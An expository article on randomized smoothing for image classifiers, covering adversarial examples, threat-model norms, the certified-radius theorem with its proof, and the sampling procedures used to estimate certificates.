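# Randomized smoothing and provable guarantees for simple properties of neural networks

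## Adversarial examples and what a certificate promises

Randomized smoothing turns a trained classifier into a new one whose answer provably stays the same under every sufficiently small change to the input. The new classifier runs many randomly perturbed copies of the input through the original and returns the most common answer. Researchers developed the method around 2018 and 2019 for image recognition, as part of a wider effort to prove properties of neural networks. Other methods in that effort reason directly from a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The guarantees concern simple properties, above all that a label does not change. Similar work has since begun on language models, where the property people most want, that a model never behaves harmfully, is much harder to define precisely.

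A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, an image classifier takes the brightness values of the pixels and returns a label such as "cat" or "dog". A neural network classifier usually computes a confidence score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. We can picture each image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. The classifier divides this space into regions by label, and the border between two regions is called a decision boundary.

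An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier mislabels it. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), who took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They found one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) stressed that networks often give these wrong answers with high confidence. It attributed the errors to the largely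 linear way networks add up their inputs, which lets thousands of tiny changes that push in the same direction produce a large change in the output.

Random noise is much less effective than adversarial changes at fooling a network. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the network still labeled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero. They attributed this to adversarial examples lying in small "pockets" of the input space, which random sampling around an image almost never hits.

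### Measuring a change

Any claim that a classifier resists attack needs a threat model, meaning the set of changes an attacker is assumed able to make. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says the threat model should also state what the attacker wants and knows. For example, someone attacking a malware detector gains by passing a malicious program off as harmless, but gains nothing by the reverse. The usual rule, taken from cryptography, is to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except fresh random numbers. Most work on images limits the size of the changes an attacker can make.

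Size requires a norm, a rule that turns a change into a single number. Take a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, which is 1,024 brightness values from 0 to 255, and divide each value by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. Write δ for the list of 1,024 changes. Three norms are in common use:

- ℓ2, ordinary straight-line distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₁₀₂₄²)
- ℓ∞, the largest change to any one pixel: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|
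- ℓ0, the number of pixels changed: ‖δ‖₀ = the count of i with δᵢ ≠ 0

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) lists several changes with an ℓ2 size of about 1.0 to give a sense of scale. Here are those changes on the small image, with their sizes in the other two norms.

| Change to the image | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel by 255 levels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
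| 10 pixels by 80 levels | 0.99 | 0.31 | 10 |
| 100 pixels by 25 levels | 0.98 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 1,000 pixels by 8 levels | 0.99 | 0.03 | 1,000 |

These changes are nearly the same size under ℓ2, but they look different. Turning one black pixel white makes a dot, while moving 1,000 pixels by 8 levels makes at most a faint haze. A popular threat model for images allows any ℓ∞ change up to 8/255, which permits the haze and forbids the other three changes. A radius therefore has no meaning without its norm, though a guarantee in one norm can imply a weaker one in another. On this image, moving all 1,024 pixels by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 size of 32 × 8/255, or about 1.004, so a guarantee covering that ℓ2 distance would also cover every ℓ∞ change up to 8/255.

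Choosing a norm and limit means assuming that changes within the limit never alter what the picture shows. It also excludes many changes an attacker could make. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models "highly limited" but defend them, arguing that a classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones. Real attackers do not keep to tiny changes. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which the attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images.

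### Why defences kept failing

The obvious way to judge a defence, attacking it and counting the successes, has a poor record. Defensive distillation, an early and promising defence, trained a second network on the confidence values of a first and cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then built three new attacks, one for each of the norms above, that succeeded on 100% of images. The older attacks had failed to find adversarial examples that already existed.

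Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found out why this kept happening. Most strong attacks follow the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to most increase the classifier's error. Of nine defences without proofs at a leading 2018 conference, seven made the gradient useless but left the adversarial examples in place. Some passed the image through a cleaning step that has no usable derivative. Because this step barely changes the image, the researchers ran it as normal when computing the label but treated it as making no change when computing the gradient. With this and similar techniques, they broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly, all within the threat models specified in the defences' own papers.

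The attacks did not contradict the claims made for adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at an ℓ∞ limit of about 8/255. But other defences kept failing. By 2020 researchers knew to test a defence with attacks designed specifically against it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still got past thirteen published defences whose authors had tried to do this. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes the same cycle of optimistic claims and stronger attacks.

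Better testing would help, but there is a limit to what it can establish. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", meaning that the defender has to show that no attack works. Random tests do this badly. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A deliberate search is much more likely to find one, but if it finds nothing, the result doesn't show whether there was nothing to find or the search was too weak.

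### What a certificate states

A certificate is a proved statement that the label is the same for every input in a stated set around a given input. For a classifier F, an input x and a radius r, it reads:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r: F(x′) = F(x)

A test result has the same form, but it covers only the x′ that somebody tried. If an attacker may change each pixel of the 32 by 32 image by up to 8 levels, and no pixel is within 8 levels of black or white, then each pixel has 17 possible values. That makes 17¹⁰²⁴ possible images, a number with 1,260 digits, which is too many to test. A proof covers them all without trying any. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), notes that a proof therefore holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. This applies only to attacks that stay inside the set.

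The certified radius is the largest change to a given input for which the certificate holds. It is usually smaller than the distance from that input to the nearest one with a different label. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, a proof gives a lower bound on this distance and a successful attack gives an upper bound. If a proof covers changes up to 0.4 and an attack succeeds at 0.9, the distance is between 0.4 and 0.9.

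A certification method is sound if it never issues a false certificate, and complete if it issues one whenever a certificate would be true. Li and colleagues explain the difference through a margin, the confidence in the correct label minus the confidence in a rival label. If the smallest value of this margin anywhere in the set is above zero for every rival, the label cannot change. A method that computes this minimum exactly is both sound and complete, but many methods compute only a guaranteed underestimate. If the true minimum is 0.3, an underestimate of 0.1 still gives a certificate, but an underestimate of −0.2 does not, even though the label is stable. Such a method is sound but incomplete, so its failure to certify does not mean that an adversarial example exists. An overestimate would be much worse, because the method could then certify an image with an adversarial example nearby.

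Randomized smoothing is incomplete, and it is sound only up to a small probability of error because it relies on random samples. Cohen and colleagues set that probability at 0.1% per certificate in most of their experiments.

Stability around a single given input is a local property, so a certificate for one photograph of a cat does not cover the next photograph. A global property ranges over all inputs. The natural global version of stability would require any two inputs within distance r of each other to get the same label. The only classifiers that meet this requirement give every input the same label, so they are useless. If we move from an image labelled "cat" to one labelled "dog" in steps shorter than r, the label has to change at some step, and the images on either side of that step violate the requirement. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*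 (2024) makes the related point that some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to a boundary, where even the local property fails.

Two papers weaken the global requirement so that a classifier can satisfy it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, require only that the confidence in each label differ by less than some ε between neighbouring inputs. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an extra label, "abstain", which fills a strip between the classes wide enough that no change of size r can cross it. A classifier that abstains on everything also satisfies this property, so the property is useful only if the classifier is accurate. Global properties take more computation to check than local ones. Katz and colleagues had to encode a copy of the network for each of the two inputs, and in 2017 their program could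 check local robustness for networks of several hundred nodes but global robustness for networks of only a few dozen. Global properties also cover many inputs that are meaningless noise, as *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) acknowledges. Most verification work still addresses the local property, according to *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), and smoothing does too.

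### Certified accuracy

Researchers evaluate a whole classifier by computing local certificates for a set of test inputs and reporting the certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. Here is an invented test set of ten images, with radii in ℓ2. The classifier abstained (declined to answer) on image 7.

| Image | True label | Answer | Certified radius |
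|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | 1.4 |
| 2 | cat | cat | 0.9 |
| 3 | dog | dog | 0.3 |
| 4 | dog | cat | 1.1 |
| 5 | dog | dog | 0.6 |
| 6 | cat | cat | 0.7 |
| 7 | cat | abstained | none |
| 8 | dog | dog | 1.2 |
| 9 | cat | dog | 0.2 |
| 10 | dog | dog | 0.1 |

Seven of the ten answers are right, so ordinary accuracy is 70%. At radius 0.5, images 1, 2, 5, 6 and 8 count, so certified accuracy is 50%. At radius 1.0, only images 1 and 8 count, so it falls to 20%. Image 4 never counts, despite its large radius, because its answer is wrong. As Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*, a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, whether or not the current label is correct.

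Now suppose someone attacks the same classifier with perturbations of size up to 0.5 and changes the label of image 10 but not of image 3. Six of the ten images are still classified correctly under this attack. The share of images that would survive every possible attack of that size is therefore either 50% or 60%, depending on image 3, which has no certificate at 0.5 and no known adversarial example. Certified accuracy is the lower figure, 50%. The proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of these ten images, so how well the result applies to other images depends, as with any test score, on how well the ten represent them.

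### A simple property

Katz and colleagues name the specification, the precise statement of what to prove, as a key challenge in verifying neural networks. Nobody has a specification for most things people want from a network, but "the label does not change" can be written as a one-line formula. The formula covers a bounded set of inputs, those within r of x, and the outputs come from a finite list, so checking whether two of them are the same takes no judgement. That the label does not change is an input-output property, a statement about which outputs a network gives on a stated set of inputs, with no reference to the network's inner workings or to effects in the world. People need judgement to choose the norm and the radius and to label the test images, but the proof itself requires none.

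That makes the property simple to state, but it is still hard to achieve. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) class robustness to small norm-bounded changes as a "toy" problem and judge it largely unsolved after a decade of work. They compare it with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. For jailbreaks, they find no formal definition of the harmful output and no meaningful bound on the prompts an attacker may try.

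## The theorem behind Gaussian smoothing

### The smoothed classifier

If adversarial examples lie in small pockets that random noise almost never hits, then a classifier that averages over random noise should mostly ignore them. Randomized smoothing puts this idea to work. Write f for the original classifier, called the base classifier, and g for the new one, the smoothed classifier, which returns f's most common label among noisy copies of the input. Formally:

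g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

ε is a list of random numbers, one for each pixel. N(0, σ²I) means that each number comes independently from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with average 0 and standard deviation σ. σ is the same for every pixel and every input. P is the exact probability over all possible noise. Nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network, so, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, users have to estimate it from samples.

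With σ = 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the noise at each pixel has a standard deviation of about 127 of the 255 levels. For a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, the noise has an ℓ2 norm of about 0.5 × √1024 = 16, while the changes that smoothing can certify at this noise level have a norm of around 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes "drown out" the small adversarial ones.

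The guarantee applies to g, not f. An attacker may find a nearby image x + δ that f mislabels, but g's prediction at x + δ depends on the whole distribution of noisy copies of that image, which overlaps with the distribution around x. The theorem uses this overlap to derive a radius around x within which g's prediction cannot change.

### The certified radius

Let cA be the most probable label among noisy copies of x, let pA be its probability, and let pB be the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns cA at every x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

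R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard Gaussian (average 0, standard deviation 1) is at most z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹(p), is the value that a draw falls at or below with probability p. For example, 90% of draws fall below about 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, and probabilities below 0.5 give negative values.

If there are only two labels, then pB = 1 − pA. The bell curve is symmetric, so Φ⁻¹(1 − pA) = −Φ⁻¹(pA), and the formula becomes

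R = σΦ⁻¹(pA)

With σ = 0.5, pA values of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 give radii of about 0.64, 1.16 and 1.55. Cutting the share of wrong votes from 10% to 1% adds 0.52 to the radius, and cutting it tenfold again adds only 0.38. The radius is infinite only when pA equals 1, which requires f to return cA almost everywhere because Gaussian noise can reach every part of the input space.

The two-class formula also works with many labels if we treat all the rivals as one class, but it can give a smaller radius than the full formula. If pA is 0.9 and the strongest rival has only 0.05, the full formula gives 0.73 instead of 0.64. If pA is 0.4 and the strongest rival has 0.2, the full formula gives about 0.15, while the two-class formula certifies no radius because pA is below one half. Either formula remains valid if we underestimate pA and overestimate pB, since both errors shrink the radius.

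More noise can increase or reduce the radius R. For a fixed pA, R is proportional to σ, but more noise also obscures the image, which lowers pA. If doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 reduced pA from 0.99 to 0.8, the radius would fall from 1.16 to 0.84.

### Finding the worst base classifier

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels, A and B. Suppose f returns A on a share pA of the noisy copies of x, and pA is more than one half. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, the smoothed classifier still returns A if f returns A on more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ.

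We know only that f returns A on at least a share pA of the noisy copies of x. Among all functions with this property, we look for the one that returns A on the smallest share of the noisy copies of x + δ. If that function still returns A on more than half of them, f must too.

We can describe any such function by the region of input space where it returns A. This region has to contain at least pA of the cloud around x. In the worst case, it contains as little as possible of the cloud around x + δ. We can treat this as a shopping problem. At each point z, the price is

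(density of the shifted cloud at z) / (density of the original cloud at z)

The ratio of the shifted density to the original density at a point is how much shifted probability we have to accept there for each unit of original probability. To collect original probability pA with the least shifted probability, we start with the points where this ratio is lowest and add points in order of increasing ratio until their total original probability reaches pA. We call the ratio at which we stop t.

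No other region that keeps at least pA of the original probability has less shifted probability. Suppose we swap part of this region for points outside it. The removed points have at most t units of shifted probability per unit of original probability, and the added points have more than t. To keep at least pA, the added points must have at least as much original probability as the removed ones, so the swap can't reduce the shifted probability. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics about the best way to tell which of two distributions a sample came from.

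For two Gaussian distributions with the same σ, one centered at x and the other at x + δ, the ratio of the shifted density to the original density at z is exp(δᵀz/σ² + a constant), where δᵀz is the sum of the products δᵢzᵢ. This ratio rises as z moves in the direction of δ and stays the same as z moves perpendicular to it. The worst region consists of the points with the lowest ratios, so it is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. To contain exactly pA of the original distribution, its boundary has to lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x.

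What remains is a one-dimensional calculation. Only the noise along the direction of δ can carry a copy across the boundary, and in any single direction the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Moving from x to x + δ brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖. The worst function therefore returns A on this share of the shifted copies:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

Since Φ(0) = 1/2, this share is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than the two-class radius, σΦ⁻¹(pA). Here are some values for σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99.

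| ℓ2 size of the shift | Lowest possible share for label A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.63 |
| 1.16 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 |

With more labels, we apply the argument twice, once to the top label and once to its rivals. The top label's share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), and no rival's share can exceed Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). These bounds meet when ‖δ‖ equals R. The formula for R contains σ/2 because the first bound falls while the second rises, so each has to cover only half the gap between Φ⁻¹(pA) and Φ⁻¹(pB).

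### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius anyone can certify from pA and pB alone. If pA and pB add up to at most 1, then for any shift δ longer than R, there is a base classifier with exactly these probabilities at x whose smoothed version does not return cA at x + δ. With two labels, it is the half-space classifier from the proof. Because this holds for every direction of δ, the set of changes we can certify is exactly an ℓ2 ball. Gaussian noise is therefore a natural choice for the ℓ2 norm, while other kinds of noise suit other threat models.

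This kind of tightness is relative to what we know about the classifier, so a particular network may have no adversarial example just outside its certified radius. A two-class classifier with a flat decision boundary does have one there, because smoothing leaves its answers unchanged and R is exactly the distance from x to the boundary.

But the gap between the certified radius and the smoothed classifier's true robust radius can also be infinite. Cohen and colleagues give an example with inputs on a line. With σ = 1, let f return B between −0.613 and 0.613 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, the noisy copies get label A about 54% of the time, so the certified radius is only 0.1. A is least likely at x = 0, because the Gaussian puts more weight on the interval when centred there than anywhere else. The smoothed classifier therefore returns A at every point on the line, and no change to the input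 can alter its answer.

Real networks lie somewhere between these cases. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed classifier for ImageNet, which contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Among images that the classifier had labelled correctly and certified at some radius R, the attack found an adversarial example within 1.5R for 17% and within 2R for 53%. Many of the certified radii were therefore within a factor of two of the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. For the remaining images, that distance could be much larger than 2R, or the attack could have been too weak.

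Extra information about f can enlarge the certificate. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) uses the gradient of the smoothed probability at x as well as its value. In the example on the line, this gradient is zero at x = 0 because the two sides are symmetric. A half-space classifier with the same pA would have a nonzero gradient there, so the gradient rules out the classifier that limited the radius to 0.1.

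On photographs, the gain in ℓ2 radius was small, but it was substantial for some other threat models, such as changes to a single colour channel. The derivatives of the smoothed probability at one point determine it everywhere. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that knowing all of them would, in principle, give the exact safe region if the classifier abstains whenever no label has a majority. But estimating even the gradient takes care, because simple sampling methods need too many samples.

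Another option is to limit how fast the base classifier's scores can change. A known limit rules out the half-space classifier, which jumps from one label to the other at its boundary. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) shows that the resulting radius is always at least as large as the one without the limit. But this approach requires some knowledge of the network's interior, and a major attraction of the original theorem is that it needs none.

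### What the proof needs from the network

The theorem makes no assumptions about f, which could be a network of any size or design, or even a function that gives random answers. The proof covers the worst function with a given pA, and every other function with the same pA does at least as well. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this lack of assumptions the "black-box" property and treats the certificate as a function of the probability alone, so nobody has to analyse billions of weights. But the certificate is useful only if pA is high, so the network still has to classify noisy images well.

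The proof requires pA to be label A's share of all the noisy copies. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) studies systems that discard some of the copies, for example those on which the network is not confident. If a system discards nine copies out of ten and label A gets 90% of the rest, then A has only 9% of all the copies. Putting 0.9 into the formula can produce a false certificate, because the share of copies that survive also changes as the input moves.

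Khilji and colleagues give a small example with inputs on a line and σ = 1. The system keeps a noisy copy only if it lands below −1, where f returns A, or above 1, where f returns B. At x = −0.1, A gets about 57.6% of the surviving votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the setup is symmetric around 0, so the smoothed label changes there, 0.1 away. Counting the discarded copies in the total gives 0.184 for A and 0.136 for B, and the full formula then gives a radius of exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also found label changes inside radii that were computed without counting discarded copies for a published confidence filter.

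### The theorem as a limit on slope

There is another way to state the same result. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most L for each unit of distance that the input moves. Write p(x) for the probability that f gives a chosen label to a noisy copy of x. Then for any f and any label,

Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz in ℓ2 distance

Salman, Yang and colleagues published this form in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), as did Levine and colleagues independently that year. The radius follows because moving the input a distance r lowers Φ⁻¹ of the top label's probability, and raises Φ⁻¹ of a rival's, by at most r/σ each. The gap Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) therefore can't close until r reaches R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

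The theorem uses Φ⁻¹ because the maximum slope of p depends on the value of p. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) gives the underlying inequality for σ = 1. For general σ, the slope of p is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the height of the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, the limit is about 0.80 per unit of distance when p is 0.5, but only 0.05 when p is 0.99, so a probability near 1 has to fall slowly at first. If we assumed the steepest slope throughout, a probability of 0.99 could reach one half after a distance of 0.61, just over half the true radius of 1.16. Applying Φ⁻¹ rescales p so that the slope limit is the same at every value.

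This version applies not only to votes but to the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as the confidence that a network assigns to a label. *MACER* (2020) derives the same radius formula for a classifier that averages confidence scores, and *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses the slope limit to bound how much the average score itself can change.

A different family of certified networks also relies on Lipschitz limits. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard feed-forward networks without attention layers are already Lipschitz, but that their constants are unknown after training. Multiplying the constants of each layer gives a valid but usually very pessimistic bound. Designers can instead build the network from layers with known constants. Smoothing leaves the network unchanged and gets a known constant from the noise,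 but it requires running the network many times for each input.

### Earlier and looser bounds

Two groups proved guarantees for Gaussian smoothing before Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found the exact radius. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues did so first, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing results from a database without revealing much about any one record. It requires enough randomness that a small change to the database has only a small effect on the probability of any result. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records.

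In this approach, two numbers, β and γ, limit the effect of a change. If an outcome has probability p before the change, its probability afterwards is at least (p − γ)/e^β and at most e^β × p + γ. Gaussian noise provides this protection against every change up to ℓ2 size L if

σ = L × √(2 ln(1.25/γ)) / β, with β at most 1

The label is safe if the lower limit for the top label is above the upper limit for every rival. We choose the β and γ that allow the largest radius L. The noise formula holds only for β up to 1, so L cannot exceed about 0.57σ, even if every noisy copy gets the same label.

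The privacy argument does have a practical advantage, because any computation after the noise preserves the guarantee. Lecuyer and colleagues could therefore add the noise after the network's first layer, as long as they limited how much that layer could magnify a change in the input.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, obtained a larger radius with Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how different two probability distributions are. Each member of the family has an order α, here greater than 1. For the noise clouds around x and x + δ, the divergence is α‖δ‖²/(2σ²). Running both clouds through f can't increase it, so the two resulting distributions over labels differ by at most this amount. They then worked out how large the divergence has to be before the most probable label can change. With two labels, this minimum is

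−ln(2M), where M = ((pA^(1−α) + pB^(1−α))/2)^(1/(1−α))

If α‖δ‖²/(2σ²) is below the minimum for at least one α, the label stays the same. The certified radius is the largest ‖δ‖ that any α allows.

Here are the radii from all three arguments for two labels and σ = 0.5, assuming we know pA exactly.

| pA | Differential privacy | Rényi divergence | Neyman-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
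| 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.28 | 1.29 | 1.55 |

All three columns describe the same smoothed classifier, so the better proof did not make it more robust. The earlier proofs certify a smaller radius because they reduce the relationship between the two clouds to one or two numbers, while the Neyman-Pearson proof compares the clouds point by point. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) restates smoothing in terms of f-differential privacy, a newer definition that retains the information β and γ discard by keeping the full trade-off between the two kinds of error in a statistical test. The connection with privacy is therefore not itself the cause of the smaller radius.

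## Estimating the certificate by sampling

We estimate pA, the share of noisy copies that receive the top label, by running the network on a limited number of them and counting the labels. Computing pA exactly would require adding up the network's answers over every possible pattern of noise. Because the count comes from a sample, a certificate based on it holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

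Cohen and colleagues published two sampling procedures. PREDICT finds the smoothed classifier's prediction, and CERTIFY finds a certified radius. Both take a number of samples, n, and a failure probability, α, which is usually 0.001.

### PREDICT and CERTIFY

PREDICT has four steps:

1. Make n noisy copies of the input, run each through the base classifier and count the votes for each label.
2. Take the two labels with the most votes and call their counts nA and nB.
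3. Compute the probability that nA + nB tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly.
4. If that probability is at most α, return the leading label. Otherwise abstain.

If n is 100, α is 0.001 and only two labels get votes, PREDICT returns the leading label only if it has at least 67 votes. A split of 60 to 40 leads to an abstention, because a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. With probability at least 1 − α, PREDICT either abstains or returns the smoothed classifier's true answer.

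CERTIFY also has to find out how large the leader's share is:

1. Run a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most common label as a guess.
2. Run n new noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for the guessed label.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on the label's true share.
4. If the bound is above one half, put it into the two-class formula and return the label with its radius, σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

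The second sample has to be new because, if the same votes both chose the label and measured its share, a label that came first by luck would have a measured share that is too high. A wrong guess in step 1 does little harm because, if the guessed label's true share is below one half, the bound exceeds one half with probability at most α, so CERTIFY almost always abstains.

The lower bound in step 3 comes from the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard statistical method from 1934. If the label got k votes out of n, the bound is the true share at which k or more votes would have probability α. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 990 of 1,000 copies get the label "cat". Using the observed share of 0.99 would give a radius of 1.16, but the lower bound is about 0.976, which gives a radius of 0.99. With 99,000 votes out of 100,000, the bound rises to 0.989 and the radius is about 0.02 below 1.16.

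### The ceiling on the radius

Even if all n copies get the same label, the certified radius is finite. If the label's true share is p, the probability of a unanimous vote is pⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives p = α^(1/n), so the largest radius CERTIFY can return is

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

Here are the values for α = 0.001.

| Samples, n | Lower bound after a unanimous vote | Largest radius | Largest radius if σ = 0.5 |
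|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in samples raises the largest certifiable radius by less than the one before. Certifying a radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 unanimous votes. This limit also explains why graphs of certified accuracy decline gradually as the radius grows and then drop suddenly to zero.

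The Clopper-Pearson bound is slightly conservative. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, improved it by drawing one extra random number, w, between 0 and 1. After a unanimous vote, the new bound is (α/w)^(1/n), which is never lower than the old one. The new bound's error rate is exactly α instead of at most α, and no valid bound based on the vote count can do better. The gain is largest for nearly unanimous votes.

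### What the confidence level means

With α = 0.001, CERTIFY issues a false certificate for any given input at most once in a thousand runs with fresh noise. As Voráček points out, this limit applies to the procedure, not to a single certificate after it has been issued. For example, when an image's leading label has a true share of 49%, CERTIFY will almost always abstain, but if it does issue a certificate, the bound behind it is certainly wrong.

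The guarantee also requires that the input be chosen independently of the noise samples. An attacker who knew the samples in advance could search for an input on which they give a misleading count.

If we certify 10,000 images at α = 0.001, we should expect up to ten false certificates. To be 99.9% confident that all 10,000 are true, we can divide α by 10,000. At n = 100,000, this lowers the ceiling on the certified radius only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to α.

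The chances of error add up in the same way over repeated attempts on one image. If 100,000 votes fall just short of a certificate, we can't draw another 100,000 and test again at the same α without raising the total chance of error.

### Cost and abstention

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, using 100,000 samples per image and one graphics card. At that rate, 50,000 ImageNet images would take more than 1,500 hours, and they certified only 500. PREDICT is much faster because it only has to identify the most likely class under noise. With 100 samples, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and classified 65% of them correctly.

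PREDICT abstains more often when it uses fewer samples. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images when using 100 samples, 4% when using 1,000 and 1% when using 10,000.

These were ordinary images, and an attacker can make abstentions much more frequent without leaving the certified radius. The certificate guarantees that the top label stays in the lead, but the lead may become too small for PREDICT to detect. For example, the worst-case classifier from the proof of the theorem has a certified radius of 1.16 when σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99. If an attacker moves the image by 1.10 towards the boundary, the top label still gets about 55% of the votes. With 100 samples, the top label needs 67 votes, so PREDICT abstains about 99% of the time. With 10,000 samples, PREDICT would nearly always answer at that distance, but the attacker could move the image by closer to 1.16, where the top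 label's share is barely above 50%.

Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top label keeps a clear lead. In this example, the label keeps at least 80% of the votes up to a distance of 0.74, and PREDICT would almost never abstain within that distance, even with only 100 samples.

The effect of a forced abstention depends on the system's fallback, which might be to pass the input to a person or switch to a simpler model. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes attackers who interfere with training so that they can trigger abstentions later. Depending on the fallback, the system then performs worse or becomes unavailable. A certificate that the label won't change doesn't protect against this.

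### Cheaper certificates

The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer samples. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) derived formulas for how the certified radius depends on n and concluded that a hundred to a thousand times fewer samples are enough, with minimal loss. Each input's certificate still holds with the same confidence. The radius shrinks mainly for inputs with nearly unanimous votes, because the largest radius that 1,000 samples can certify is about a third smaller than with 100,000.

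Voráček also keeps the guarantee for each input but lets the number of samples vary. Often we only want to know whether an image is safe at one particular radius, and it may be clear after ten votes that it can't be certified. Stopping whenever the votes look decisive would normally invalidate the bound. A confidence sequence makes early stopping valid by giving bounds that all hold at once with probability 1 − α, however long the sampling goes on. One version checks the count after 2, 4, 8, 16, ... samples and allows error probabilities of α/2, α/6, α/12, α/20, ..., which sum to α over infinitely many checks.

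*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compares a confidence sequence with the ordinary procedure. The confidence sequence took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8, with nearly the same certified accuracy.

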